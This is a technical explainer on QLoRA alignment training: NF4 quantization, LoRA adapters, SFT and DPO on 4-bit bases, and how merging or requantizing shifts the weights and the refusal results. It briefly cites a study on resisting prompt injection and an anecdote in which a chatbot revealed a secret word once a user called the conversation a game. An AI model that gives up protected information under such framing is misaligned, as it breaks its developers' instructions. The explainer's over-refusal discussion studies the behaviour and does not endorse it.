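# QLoRA alignment on 4-bit base models, and how behaviour changes after merging or requantization

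## What QLoRA is, and which models come out of it

QLoRA is a method for fine-tuning large language models with little memory. It keeps the model's weights frozen in a 4-bit format and trains a small set of additional 16-bit weights, called the adapter. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) used it to fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB graphics card, and a model half that size fits on a 24 GB consumer card. Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the 65-billion-weight model needs more than 780 GB.

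One use of QLoRA is alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The training produces only an adapter, which has to be combined with a set of base weights before anyone can use the model. There are several ways to combine them, and they yield models with different weights. A refusal rate measured on one of these models is evidence about the others only to the extent that the differences in weights don't affect refusals.

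### Weights, 16-bit numbers and quantization

A language model consists mostly of matrices. Text enters as lists of numbers, each layer multiplies these lists by its matrices, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The numbers in the matrices are called weights. Training sets their values, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them.

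A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only a limited set of values. The two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, both store a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Float16 uses 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. Bfloat16, which QLoRA normally uses for computation, has 8 and 7, which gives it a far wider range but a larger rounding step, the gap between neighbouring values. In floating-point formats this step grows with the size of the number. For weights around 0.03, it is about 0.00012 in bfloat16 and 0.000015 in float16.

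Quantization converts weights to a format with fewer bits. In a simple 8-bit scheme, the software multiplies every weight in a matrix by a constant that scales the largest absolute value to 127, then rounds each result to the nearest whole number. It stores the whole numbers and the constant. Dividing the whole numbers by the constant (dequantization) gives values close to the original weights but rarely equal to them. Storing these values in 16 bits does not recover the information lost in rounding.

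One very large weight can make this scheme much less accurate, because it stretches the range and leaves the many ordinary weights with only a few codes near zero. The usual remedy is to split the matrix into short blocks, each with its own constant, so that an outlier affects only the other weights in its block.

### NF4, the format of the frozen weights

QLoRA usually stores the frozen weights in NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat. Four bits can distinguish sixteen codes, and each code stands for one fixed level between −1 and 1. To four decimals, the levels are:

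−1, −0.6962, −0.5251, −0.3949, −0.2844, −0.1848, −0.0911, 0, 0.0796, 0.1609, 0.2461, 0.3379, 0.4407, 0.5626, 0.7230, 1

Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, gives a clear account of the conversion. With QLoRA's block size, it runs as follows:

1. Cut the matrix into blocks of 64 weights.
2. Find the largest absolute value in each block. This is the block scale, M.
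3. Divide every weight in the block by M, which brings all of them into the range from −1 to 1. Pick the nearest of the sixteen levels and store its code.
4. When a computation needs the weights, look up the level for each code and multiply it by M.

Step 4 produces the dequantized base, Ŵ. It differs from the original weights W by the quantization error, E = Ŵ − W.

The levels lie close together near zero and far apart at the ends because trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution, with most values near the middle. Dettmers and colleagues tested this on a 7B LLaMA model and rejected normality for 7.5% of the neurons, where chance alone would account for 5%. To build the levels, their code takes evenly spaced probabilities, finds the corresponding points on the normal curve, and divides them by the largest, 1.848. For example, the level 0.3379 comes from the point 0.6245, which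 has 73.4% of the distribution below it. The negative side has one level fewer than the positive side, which leaves room for an exact zero.

The QLoRA paper describes NF4 as information-theoretically optimal for normally distributed weights because each level represents an equal share of them. Yoshida showed that this cannot be quite right, because dividing the weights by their block maximum changes their distribution in a way that depends on block size. In a 13B LLaMA model, each level represented between 2% and 9% of the weights, whereas equal use would mean 6.25%. This matters little in practice because codes designed for equal use did worse than NF4 in Yoshida's experiments, and QLoRA's measured results do not depend on the claim.

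For example, suppose a block's largest weight is 0.10 and another of its weights is W = 0.0300. (Bfloat16 stores this as 0.03003, but the difference is small enough to ignore here.) Dividing W by the block scale of 0.10 gives 0.30. The two nearest levels are 0.2461 and 0.3379, and 0.30 is just above their midpoint of 0.2920, so it rounds up to 0.3379. Multiplying by 0.10 gives Ŵ = 0.03379, so E = +0.00379.

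That error is about an eighth of the weight. This is a fairly bad case because 0.30 lies so close to the midpoint; a weight of 0.0340 in the same block would be off by only 0.0002. The size and sign of E for a given weight also depend on the largest weight in its block. If that were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the same W would normalize to 0.60 and round down to 0.5626, and the error would be −0.00187.

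The 32-bit scale for each block of 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is noticeable when the weights themselves have only four bits. QLoRA therefore quantizes the scales too, which the paper calls double quantization. It subtracts their mean, divides them into groups of 256, and stores each scale as an 8-bit number, with one 32-bit constant per group. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, saving about 3 GB on a 65B model.

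According to *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025), NF4's levels at −1, 0 and 1 preserve zeros exactly and keep the largest weight of each block at full 16-bit precision. Double quantization rounds the block's scale, so only the zeros stay exact, and every other weight in the block shifts by the same small proportion. The worked example treats the scale of 0.10 as exact.

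### The adapter

The second half of QLoRA is older. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave a model's weights alone during fine-tuning and to train a correction of a restricted form instead. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is

D = sBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and s is a fixed scale. The number r is the rank, and it is small. In the original formulation s = α/r, with α a constant that the developer picks. The product BA has the same shape as the weight matrix, so adding D to the weights makes sense entry by entry.

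The saving comes from the small size of A and B. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries. With r = 64, A and B together have about 524,000, or 3% of that; with r = 16 they have less than 1%. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank even when the weight matrix does not. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. Low rank restricts the pattern of entries in D, but D still generally has a nonzero entry for every weight in the matrix, and most of these entries can be very small.

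Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it would without the adapter.

QLoRA puts such an adapter next to an NF4 base. For an input x, a layer computes

y = Ŵx + sBAx

The software dequantizes the stored weights to bfloat16, multiplies the input by them, sends the same input through A and B, and adds the two results. During the backward pass, the gradient (which the optimizer uses to determine which way to change each number) passes through the dequantized weights and reaches A and B. Only these two matrices change. For their chatbots, Dettmers and colleagues set r = 64 and α = 16, so s = 0.25, and attached adapters to every linear layer.

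Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, describe the quantizer in QLoRA as upstream of the adapter. The 4-bit rounding happens once, before training, and applies only to the base weights W, not to the update D. The training loss is therefore computed on a model with 4-bit rounding error in its base but not in its update.

Suppose the trained adapter adds D = +0.0004 to the weight in the example. The quantization error in that weight, +0.00379, is more than nine times as large.

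### What alignment training changes, and how to describe the result

Alignment training commonly takes two forms. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good responses and adjusts the trainable weights to make those responses more probable. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgment about which is better. Both can use the same data. Dettmers and colleagues trained on 160,800 human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, but they kept only the preferred response from each pair, so their training was supervised fine-tuning.

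Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that it can take the place of a more complicated procedure, in which developers first train a separate reward model on human preferences and then apply reinforcement learning. DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x with preferred reply y_w and rejected reply y_l, the loss is

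−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. If training starts from the reference model, both ratios are initially 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in the update.

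Both forms run on a 4-bit base with standard tools. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the documentation of a widely used training library, gives a QLoRA configuration with NF4, bfloat16 computation and double quantization. It recommends adapter learning rates of 0.0002 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.000005 for DPO, which is forty times smaller. The lower rate is some reason to expect smaller values of D from preference training, although the size of an update also depends on the number of steps and the data.

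This training most often targets refusal, where a model declines to do what the prompt asks. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and it depends on what the evaluator counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a language-model judge instructed to look for direct refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", and also supplies a five-step severity scale. Step 1 is a plain answer, step 2 is hedged or partial help, step 3 is a clear refusal, step 4 is a refusal that cites policy, and step 5 is a shutdown that blocks even safe, related requests. Counting from step 2 upwards gives a higher refusal rate than counting from step 3 on the same responses.

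Over-refusal is declining harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for it, follows the definition common among developers, that a model over-refuses when it withholds a helpful response although a safe and plausible one exists. Its examples include "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. QLoRA's own chatbot also refused a harmless request, to reverse the words of a sentence about being a cool dude. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user wanted. Refusal rates should be reported alongside over-refusal rates, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate but no helpfulness.

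Alignment training can also reduce a model's general ability, for example in mathematics or reading comprehension. This loss is called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pre-trained model's score on a general evaluation suite minus the same model's score after safety training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the reference model's average score over a set of benchmarks minus the aligned model's average. A reference model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning, and a tax measured from there leaves out any ability lost at that earlier stage. Both measures isolate the effect of training only if nothing else about the two models has changed, including their number format.

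### The models that one training run can yield

The adapter file contains A and B but not the base weights. The model a user ends up with depends on which base they load with the adapter and how they store the result.

| Model | Weights in use | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Ŵ in 4 bits, with the adapter beside it in 16 bits | Load the 4-bit base and run the adapter alongside. This is the model that was trained. |
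| (b) | Ŵ + D in 16 bits | Dequantize the 4-bit base, add the update, store the sum. |
| (c) | W + D in 16 bits | Load the original weights, add the update, store the sum. |
| (d) | Ŵ + D or W + D in a low-bit format | Quantize (b) or (c) again. |

Model (a) needs no further rounding of the weights. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a system of this type, which runs a 35-billion-parameter model from a solid-state drive. The system keeps the adapter as a separate 42 MB file, partly because quantizing a merged version would erase most of the update, and the paper reports no measurable slowdown in generating text. In *Scale-QLoRA*, however, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 5.6% more delay in processing the prompt and 24% more in generating the response, though from one run at one batch setting. Model (a) also relies on the serving software to apply the whole adapter.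 Sandha and colleagues found that their serving engine left the adapter off 80 of a 120B model's projection matrices without raising an error.

Merging, which produces (b) and (c), removes the extra computation. It adds D to a set of base weights and stores the sum as ordinary weights, producing a standalone model that any serving program can load. Hu and colleagues included merging in the method from the start, as the reason their adapters, unlike earlier ones, need not slow a model down. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual for the library that implements these adapters, documents a single command for merging, `merge_and_unload()`.

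It is easy to choose between (b) and (c) without noticing. The general loading example in Hugging Face's training guide loads the base model with no quantization setting, attaches the adapter, and merges it. For an adapter from ordinary LoRA training, this reproduces the trained model up to 16-bit rounding. For a QLoRA adapter, the same code produces model (c), because it adds D to weights that were not used in training. Before rounding to 16 bits, (b) and (c) differ by exactly E at every weight.

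Both merged models lose the small size of the 4-bit base. A 65B model takes about 130 GB in 16 bits and roughly a quarter of that in NF4, so there is a strong incentive to quantize the merged weights again, which produces model (d). Li and colleagues write the full sequence for a 4-bit base as W′ = requant(dequant(W) + (α/r)BA), where W is the stored 4-bit matrix. The outer rounding acts on the base and the update together, which never happened during training. The new format can also differ from NF4. Li and colleagues use NVFP4 and MXFP4, 4-bit formats whose levels differ from NF4's and whose blocks hold 16 and 32 weights respectively, so a merged weight can be grouped with different weights and given a different scale when it is requantized.

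## How an adapter learns aligned behaviour on a 4-bit base

QLoRA computes its training loss using the dequantized base Ŵ, so the adapter learns an update D fitted to Ŵ rather than to the original weights W. Part of D may compensate for the quantization error E instead of teaching the new behaviour. In preference training, Ŵ usually also serves as the reference model to which the loss compares the model being trained.

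### One training step

In supervised fine-tuning, one step on a prompt and its preferred response runs as follows:

1. In each layer, the software dequantizes the weights and computes the output y = (Ŵ + D)x from the input x.
2. At the end of the network, it compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens of the preferred response. This gives the loss.
3. It then works backwards through the layers. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output y, the gradient is s·g(Ax)ᵀ for B, s·Bᵀgxᵀ for A, and (Ŵ + D)ᵀg for the input x.
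4. The optimizer adjusts A and B. The gradient for x continues to the layer before, where it takes the place of g.

The base weights Ŵ stay frozen, but they still affect what A and B learn. Each adapter's input x is computed with the dequantized weights of all earlier layers, and its gradient g is backpropagated through those of all later layers. An adapter therefore responds to rounding errors across the whole network as well as those in its own matrix. In the first step, only B receives a nonzero gradient, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B, which starts at zero.

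The adapter takes up little memory. For a 7B LLaMA model with a batch size of one, Dettmers and colleagues counted 5,048 MB for the 4-bit base and 26 MB for an adapter with 0.2% as many weights. Developers therefore have room for adapters on every linear layer, and the experiments suggest that they need them. The 7B model matched the quality of full fine-tuning with adapters on all linear layers, regardless of rank, but not with adapters on only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, a common choice at the time.

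### What the update has to make up for

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProjQ*, give a useful way to split the adapter's task. Suppose that the ideal weights for the new behaviour are W + S, where S is the change that the behaviour requires in the original model. For Ŵ + D to equal W + S, the update has to be

D = S − E

The term S produces the new behaviour, and −E cancels the rounding error. In the earlier example, E was +0.00379. If the new behaviour requires S = +0.0004 at that weight, the ideal update to the 4-bit base is −0.00339, which is more than eight times the size of S and has the opposite sign.

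Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) call this a "dual burden" in *Accurate and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Quantized Large Language Models* and see signs of it in training curves. In their QLoRA runs, the loss stayed well above that of ordinary LoRA, and the gradients were still large late in training. They interpret this as underfitting, with the adapter unable to do both jobs at once.

However, the training does not optimise for W + S directly, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of tokens in the training data. The gradients counteract a rounding error only where it raises the loss on those data. A dataset of refusals, for example, produces gradients against errors that make refusals less likely, but few against errors that affect long division. Some errors will happen to favour the desired responses, and the gradients do not counteract them. The share of D that compensates for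 rounding errors therefore depends on the data, and nobody can determine it from the adapter file, which contains only the combined result.

### How much of the error a low-rank update can offset

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping the r largest patterns gives the best rank-r approximation, which is accurate if the sizes fall off quickly.

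The singular values of E should fall off slowly. Whether a weight rounds up or down has little to do with how its neighbours round, so E looks much like random noise, which has close to full rank. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent errors with equal variance, the 64 largest singular values account for only about 6% of the sum of squared errors. A rank-64 adapter that only cancelled E would leave the root-mean-square error at 97% of its original size and have no capacity left for S.

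Tests on real models partly support this picture. *LQER* (2024), which corrects quantized models with low-rank matrices and no fine-tuning, found that a plain SVD correction with a rank of about 64 still fell short of the 16-bit model. But weight errors matter only through their effect on a layer's output, and some inputs are much larger than others. *ASER* (2024) compared E with the product of E and typical inputs in layer 30 of LLaMA3-8B. The product had a few large patterns and many small ones, which makes it easier to approximate than E. Less than 1% of the 4,096 channels caused an order of magnitude more error than the rest.

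So an adapter can repair a fair amount of the damage to a layer's output even though, after training, Ŵ + D is still almost as far from the 16-bit weights as Ŵ was. The model can still perform well because all the adapters were trained with the remaining errors in place.

### The reference model in preference training

With DPO, the loss also depends on the 4-bit base through the reference model. In the usual QLoRA setup, the model in training, π, has the weights Ŵ + D, and the reference π_ref has the weights Ŵ, not W. According to *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used implementation, the reference is the model as it was before DPO began, unless the developer supplies another. A new adapter has B = 0, so that starting model is the 4-bit base. The software can compute the reference probabilities by running the same network with the adapter switched off, which avoids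 storing a second copy in memory.

To see what this means for merging, let p(y|x; V) be the probability that a model with weights V gives to reply y, and write ℓ(V) for log p(y_w|x; V) − log p(y_l|x; V). A positive ℓ means that the model gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. The DPO loss then simplifies to

−log σ( β [ℓ(Ŵ + D) − ℓ(Ŵ)] )

Training raises ℓ above its value in the 4-bit base. Suppose ℓ(Ŵ) = −30 for a harmful prompt, so the harmful reply is far more probable than the refusal, and training brings ℓ(Ŵ + D) to +10. With β = 0.1, this gain of 40 reduces the loss from 0.69 to about 0.02, which suggests that the model has learned to prefer the refusal.

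If the developer now merges D into W, the relevant quantities become ℓ(W + D) and ℓ(W), and neither appears in the loss. Suppose ℓ(W) = −45. Even if D produces the same gain of 40 on the original weights, ℓ(W + D) is −5, and the harmful reply is again more probable. These numbers are invented, and ℓ(W) could just as well be higher than ℓ(Ŵ). The gain may also differ, since the network is not linear and training adjusted D only on top of Ŵ. The margins in the training log therefore apply only to the 4-bit model. Supervised fine-tuning has no reference model, so merging can change the result there only through the weights.

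The logged margin is also a limited measure of refusal at any precision. The margin would be the same if ℓ had risen from −60 to −20, but the harmful reply would still be more likely than the preferred one. Hugging Face notes that DPO usually widens the margin more by making the rejected reply less likely than by making the preferred one more likely.

Switching off the adapter to get the DPO reference model works only if the adapter starts at zero. A developer who runs supervised fine-tuning and continues with the same adapter starts DPO from Ŵ + D₁, where D₁ is the update from the first stage. Switching the adapter off would then give the model before fine-tuning, so the trainer has to keep a frozen copy of D₁ or store the reference probabilities in advance. If the 16-bit model is used as the reference, the two log-ratios are not zero at the start, and some of the training signal comes from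 rounding error rather than the preference data.

### What the QLoRA paper tested

Dettmers and colleagues concluded in 2023 that 4-bit adapter training matches 16-bit training. They based this on three benchmarks:

- **GLUE**, a set of language-understanding tasks. RoBERTa-large scored 88.6 with full 16-bit fine-tuning and 88.6 with QLoRA. The 4-bit format in this test was an ordinary 4-bit float, not NF4.
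- **Super-NaturalInstructions**, which tests whether a model can carry out written task descriptions. A T5 model with 3 billion weights scored 55.4 with 16-bit LoRA and 55.3 with an NF4 base.
- **MMLU**, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The team fine-tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on two instruction datasets. The average was 53.0 with a 16-bit base and 53.1 with NF4 (the eight NF4 scores in the paper actually average 53.0).

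The MMLU averages agree more closely than the individual runs. On the FLAN v2 dataset, for example, NF4 was 1.3 points worse at 33B and 1.4 points better at 65B. The paper states that it did not establish a match with full fine-tuning at those two sizes.

None of these tests measured refusal. Every run used a supervised loss, so the paper has no results for DPO or any other preference training. Human raters and GPT-4 compared the 4-bit chatbots with other systems, such as ChatGPT and Vicuna, but not with 16-bit versions trained on the same data. The only quantitative safety test measured social bias, on which the 65B chatbot scored 43.5 and the untuned LLaMA model scored 66.6 (lower is better). The difference shows an effect of fine-tuning, but not whether a 16-bit base would have changed the result.

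The paper offers only anecdotes about refusal. In one, the developers told the chatbot to keep a word secret. It refused a direct request for the word but revealed it when the user called the conversation a game.

The paper's data suggest that the MMLU result can't replace the missing tests. Of eight training datasets, FLAN v2 produced the best 65B model on MMLU but the worst 65B chatbot, which reached 48% of ChatGPT's score, compared with 99% for the best chatbot. Models with equal exam scores can behave very differently in conversation, so MMLU may not predict refusal, which is a conversational behaviour.

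### Later changes to the method

Later papers found gaps between LoRA and QLoRA on some tasks and proposed several ways to close them. Before training, *LoftQ* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) quantizes W, uses SVD to find the best rank-r approximation of W − Ŵ, and loads this into the adapter. It can then subtract the approximation from W, quantize what remains, and repeat. This is meant to start Ŵ + D close to W, so that fine-tuning has less quantization error to correct.

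Shen and colleagues' Q-BLoRA averages neighbouring inputs in groups of λ, which shortens the adapter's input, and repeats each of the adapter's outputs λ times. Making the adapter's input and output smaller allows a rank λ times higher with the same number of trainable weights.

| Test | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA, 4-bit | Modified method, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B trained on Alpaca (Dettmers and colleagues) | 38.4 | 39.0 | – |
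| MMLU, LLaMA-7B trained on Alpaca (Shen and colleagues) | 41.3 | 38.4 | 41.4 (Q-BLoRA) |
| GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B (Li and colleagues) | 36.9 | 35.1 | 35.0 (LoftQ) |
| GSM8K, LLaMA-2-13B (Li and colleagues) | 43.1 | 39.9 | 45.0 (LoftQ) |

GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

The two MMLU rows use the same model and training data, but only one shows QLoRA scoring lower than 16-bit training. The 4-bit scores are close, at 39.0 and 38.4, so most of the difference comes from the 16-bit runs, which scored almost three points higher in the later paper. The gap therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the 16-bit baseline, and parity under one training recipe may not carry over to another.

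The gains from the new methods are uneven too. LoftQ added five points on the 13B model and nothing on the 7B model. Its apparent lead over 16-bit LoRA also disappeared when weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting, raised the LoRA baseline to 45.3. Q-BLoRA's result holds for λ = 2, which the team chose by experiment. With λ = 4, the same model scored 38.2, no better than QLoRA. One control does support the rounding-error explanation. The reshaped adapter helped only on a quantized base; on an unquantized one, it scored 41.3, the same as ordinary LoRA.

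LoftQ's gains are much clearer at lower precision. At 2 bits, QLoRA failed to converge on either LLaMA-2 model, while LoftQ reached 20.9% and 25.4% on GSM8K. With LoftQ, the adapter update D partially corrects the quantization error E from the first step, and this correction would introduce an error if D were later merged into the original weights W. Switching off the adapter also no longer restores the model that training started from, so a DPO trainer that gets its reference model this way would use the wrong one. Both problems also apply to *QuAILoRA* (2024) and *CLoQ* (2025), which start from a non-zero adapter too, but choose it using sample inputs.

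ProjQ changes the quantization instead. It finds the directions in which the error in a layer's output is largest, removes them from the sample inputs, and quantizes the weights again with a solver that now reduces error mainly in the remaining directions. After a few rounds, more of the error lies in a small number of directions that an adapter can correct. Yu and colleagues prove that this helps if the adapter's rank is large enough to both correct the error and learn the new behaviour, and if the procedure actually concentrates the error.

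The main experiments on ProjQ use 2 and 3 bits. At 3 bits, a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B averaged 67.1% on common-sense questions with ProjQ and 66.4% with LoftQ. The 16-bit model averaged 68.1%. On GSM8K, 3-bit LoftQ did better than 3-bit ProjQ, scoring 37.7% against 35.2%. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *QWHA*, attribute the limited capacity of such adapters to their low-rank form and replace it with one based on a different matrix transform.

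All of these comparisons measure language modelling, knowledge or reasoning. They show that rounding error can interfere with learning, especially below 4 bits, but they don't show how it affects refusals.

### Preference training on a 4-bit base

In *EAGER*, Gungor, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closer to alignment training. They wanted small models that answer cybersecurity questions and resist prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a question to override the developer's. They used DPO to train rank-64 adapters on a frozen NF4 base with only 100 preference examples, and another language model judged which outputs were safe. The learning rates were between 0.00014 and 0.0002, at least fourteen times what Hugging Face suggests for adapters in its DPO documentation. Preference training therefore doesn't always use the low learning rates that would keep D small.

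Averaged over six models and four question sets, attacks succeeded 4.1 times less often against QLoRA models trained with DPO than against those without the DPO stage. This is good evidence that preference gradients can pass through a 4-bit base and change behaviour. It doesn't show whether a 16-bit base would have done better, because the experiment has no DPO run on 16-bit weights with the same data. The paper describes the reference model only as the model after supervised fine-tuning and doesn't give its precision.

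In that experiment, the reduction was also 4.1-fold relative to models fine-tuned with 16-bit LoRA, so the LoRA and QLoRA models must have been about equally easy to attack. Both were roughly 1.6 times as easy to attack as the original models. This similarity suggests that the 4-bit base did not make ordinary fine-tuning more harmful. But both sets of models were trained to answer multiple-choice questions, not to refuse requests, so the comparison doesn't show how well an adapter learns to refuse.

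A literature search found no study that trains LoRA and QLoRA adapters on the same refusal or preference data and compares the resulting refusal rates or preference scores. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses both refusal training and DPO, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trains reasoning models to refuse harmful questions, but both compare LoRA with full fine-tuning rather than a 16-bit base with a 4-bit one. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, warns that 4-bit QLoRA can substantially degrade the safety alignment a model had before quantization, but this does not show how much alignment an adapter can teach afterwards.

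## Merging into the original weights or into the dequantized 4-bit weights

A 16-bit merge of a QLoRA adapter is either Ŵ + D, the trained model up to rounding, or W + D. Because Ŵ = W + E,

W + D = (Ŵ + D) − E

Merging into the original weights therefore gives the trained model minus the quantization error E. Removing E repairs the damage that 4-bit rounding did to the base model. However, if part of D compensates for that damage, that part stays in the merged weights and becomes an error itself, because the damage it offset is gone.

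In the running example, W = 0.0300, Ŵ = 0.03379 and D = +0.0004. The merged weight is 0.03419 with the dequantized base and 0.0304 with the original one. The gap between them is E, so the choice of base changes this weight far more than the training did.

The choice also affects layers without an adapter. Some developers attach adapters only to the attention matrices, but the quantizer rounds almost every linear layer. In a layer without an adapter, D is zero, so merging into the dequantized weights stores Ŵ, while merging into the original weights stores W. The two merges produce the same weights only in layers that the developer excluded from quantization, where E is zero.

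### How closely Ŵ + D matches the trained model

The trained model keeps Ŵ and the adapter separate. A merge adds them and rounds each sum to a value the 16-bit format can store. In bfloat16, neighbouring values just above 0.03125 are about 0.00024 apart, so the merge stores 0.03419 as 0.03418. The rounding error at this weight cannot exceed 0.00012, about a thirtieth of E. But the error can still be large compared with D, and an update much smaller than the rounding step may disappear. Float16 preserves the sum better because its step is smaller.

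Such differences can change the model's outputs. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user merged a 32-bit adapter into a base loaded in bfloat16. The model turned each sentence into 4,096 numbers, only about 10% of which stayed the same after the merge. For one sentence, the root-mean-square difference was 0.046 and the largest difference was 0.5. Someone replied that this was expected and that stronger quantization makes the discrepancy bigger. The thread doesn't give the size of the numbers themselves, so it is hard to tell whether the change would matter in use.

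### Which merge should be closer to the intended behaviour

If a developer has tested the 4-bit model with its adapter and wants the merged model to behave the same way, Ŵ + D is the better choice whatever D contains, because it reproduces the tested weights. Its refusal rate should closely match the one measured on the 4-bit model, whereas W + D needs to be tested separately.

Another developer may want the model that the same training would have produced without quantization. That target is W + S, where S is the change needed to produce the new behaviour in the original model. Either merge could be closer to this target.

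Suppose that the adapter cancels only a part C of the quantization error, so D = S − C. Subtracting the target from each merge gives

(Ŵ + D) − (W + S) = E − C

(W + D) − (W + S) = −C

Merging the adapter into the dequantized 4-bit weights keeps any quantization error that the adapter did not correct. Merging it into the original weights avoids quantization error, but the adapter still applies its correction for that error, so the merged weights are off by the size of the correction.

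If S is +0.0004 for the example weight, the target is 0.0304. If the adapter cancels none of the error, D is +0.0004, so W + D hits the target and Ŵ + D is 0.00379 too high. If the adapter cancels all of the error, D is −0.00339, so Ŵ + D hits the target and W + D is 0.02661, which is 0.00379 too low. For a single weight, the two merges miss the target by the same amount when the adapter cancels half the error.

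Across a whole matrix, merging into the original weights gives a smaller weight error. If the quantization errors behave like random noise, a rank-64 adapter that cancels as much as it can removes only 6% of the squared error, which leaves Ŵ + D with 97% of the root-mean-square error, as calculated earlier. The error in W + D would be the adapter's correction itself, which is about 24% of the original root-mean-square error (√0.06 ≈ 0.24).

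Distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, though, because behaviour depends on the effect of E − C and of C on the inputs that the layer normally receives. An adapter that concentrates on the few most damaging input channels may cancel more than half of the squared error in the output while barely changing the total weight error. In that case, Ŵ + D would be the closer merge in its outputs.

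So W + D should do better when the 4-bit base has lost a lot of ability and the adapter has recovered little of it, for example after a short training run with a low rank or narrow data. Ŵ + D should do better when the adapter has repaired most of the damage to the layers' outputs. Longer training, a higher rank and adapters on every layer make that more likely.

LoftQ adapters are clearly better merged as Ŵ + D, because they start out approximating −E. Hugging Face's *Quantization*, a guide to training adapters on quantized models, recommends applying LoftQ to as many layers as possible. The full LoftQ procedure also changes the quantized base, so the developer must keep that modified base for the merge. Hugging Face offers a simpler function that performs one round and leaves the quantized weights unchanged.

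The calculation above treats each layer separately. In a real network, merging into W also changes the outputs of earlier layers, so an adapter can receive inputs that differ from those it was trained on, even if it corrected none of the error in its own matrix.

### What common tools store

PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, merges with the command `merge_and_unload()`. The result depends on how the developer loaded the base model.

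With an unquantized base, the command stores W + D. The merging examples in Hugging Face's *LoRA* manual all use unquantized bases, and its merging instructions don't cover 4-bit bases. The manual also documents `merge_adapter()`, which keeps the adapter in memory so the developer can unmerge it later.

With a 4-bit base, PEFT dequantizes each layer, adds the update, and rounds the sum back to 4 bits. An error trace in the forum thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora* shows the line of PEFT's code that dequantizes the weights. PEFT warns that a model merged this way "may get different generations due to rounding errors". The command's name does not indicate that the merged weights are rounded to 4 bits again.

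To store Ŵ + D in 16 bits, the developer has to dequantize the base before attaching the adapter. A script by ChrisHayduk, published on GitHub, does it as follows:

1. Load the base model in NF4 with double quantization.
2. Dequantize every 4-bit layer to bfloat16 and replace it with an ordinary linear layer.
3. Attach the adapter to this 16-bit model, call `merge_and_unload()`, and save the result.

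Step 1 quantizes the original weights again, so the settings have to match those used in training. A different 4-bit format, for example, would give a different Ŵ, and the merged model would differ from the trained one. The posted code drops the bias terms (constants that some models add to a layer's output), and a commenter supplied a correction. Another line fails with newer versions of bitsandbytes, the script's quantization library. One user merged a 7B model with only 5 to 6 GB of graphics card memory and 14 GB of main memory by moving the dequantized layers to main memory.

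Merging into 4-bit layers and dequantizing afterwards loses precision that dequantizing first would keep, because PEFT rounds the sum to 4 bits during the merge. When PEFT added support for merging into 4-bit layers, a commenter suggested merging in this order, and ChrisHayduk mistakenly thought that the new feature did the same thing as the script.

| Procedure | Stored weights |
|---|---|
| Load the base in 16 bits, attach the adapter, merge | W + D |
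| Load the base in 4 bits, dequantize it, attach the adapter, merge | Ŵ + D |
| Load the base in 4 bits, attach the adapter, merge | Ŵ + D, rounded to 4 bits again |
| The same, then dequantize | Ŵ + D, rounded to 4 bits again and written as 16-bit numbers |

An earlier version of Hugging Face's DPO documentation advised developers to "first dequantize the base model, then merge the adapter", citing Benjamin Marie, who had tested several ways of merging. It also linked to a similar script by Jon Durbin, `qmerge.py`. The general loading example in Hugging Face's training guide instead merges the adapter into the original weights. Developers can therefore get different weights from the same adapter depending on which page they follow.

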